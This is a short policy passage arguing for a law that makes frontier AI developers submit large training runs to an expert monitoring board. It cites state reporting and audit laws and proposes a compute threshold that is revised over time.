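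Only a law can make every developer accept a board, so that careless companies don't gain an advantage when a careful one pauses. A law is also needed to hold a company to a pause if it changes its mind, and to give a government agency the power to act on the board's warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the authority to approve or reject the training of new models. That plan is for a single national project, but the same principle could apply to private companies.

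Some laws already require outside scrutiny or reporting. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of AI, normally every three months. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These provisions would give a board useful information, but neither requires developers to get anyone's permission for a training run.

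A first federal law could be as narrow as the FDA's rule on emergency research, and require a monitoring board only for the largest training runs. Congress could set the threshold by the amount of computing a run uses. The regulator would need to revise that threshold regularly, because Carpenter and Ezell note that better methods may let smaller organisations build powerful models with less computing.
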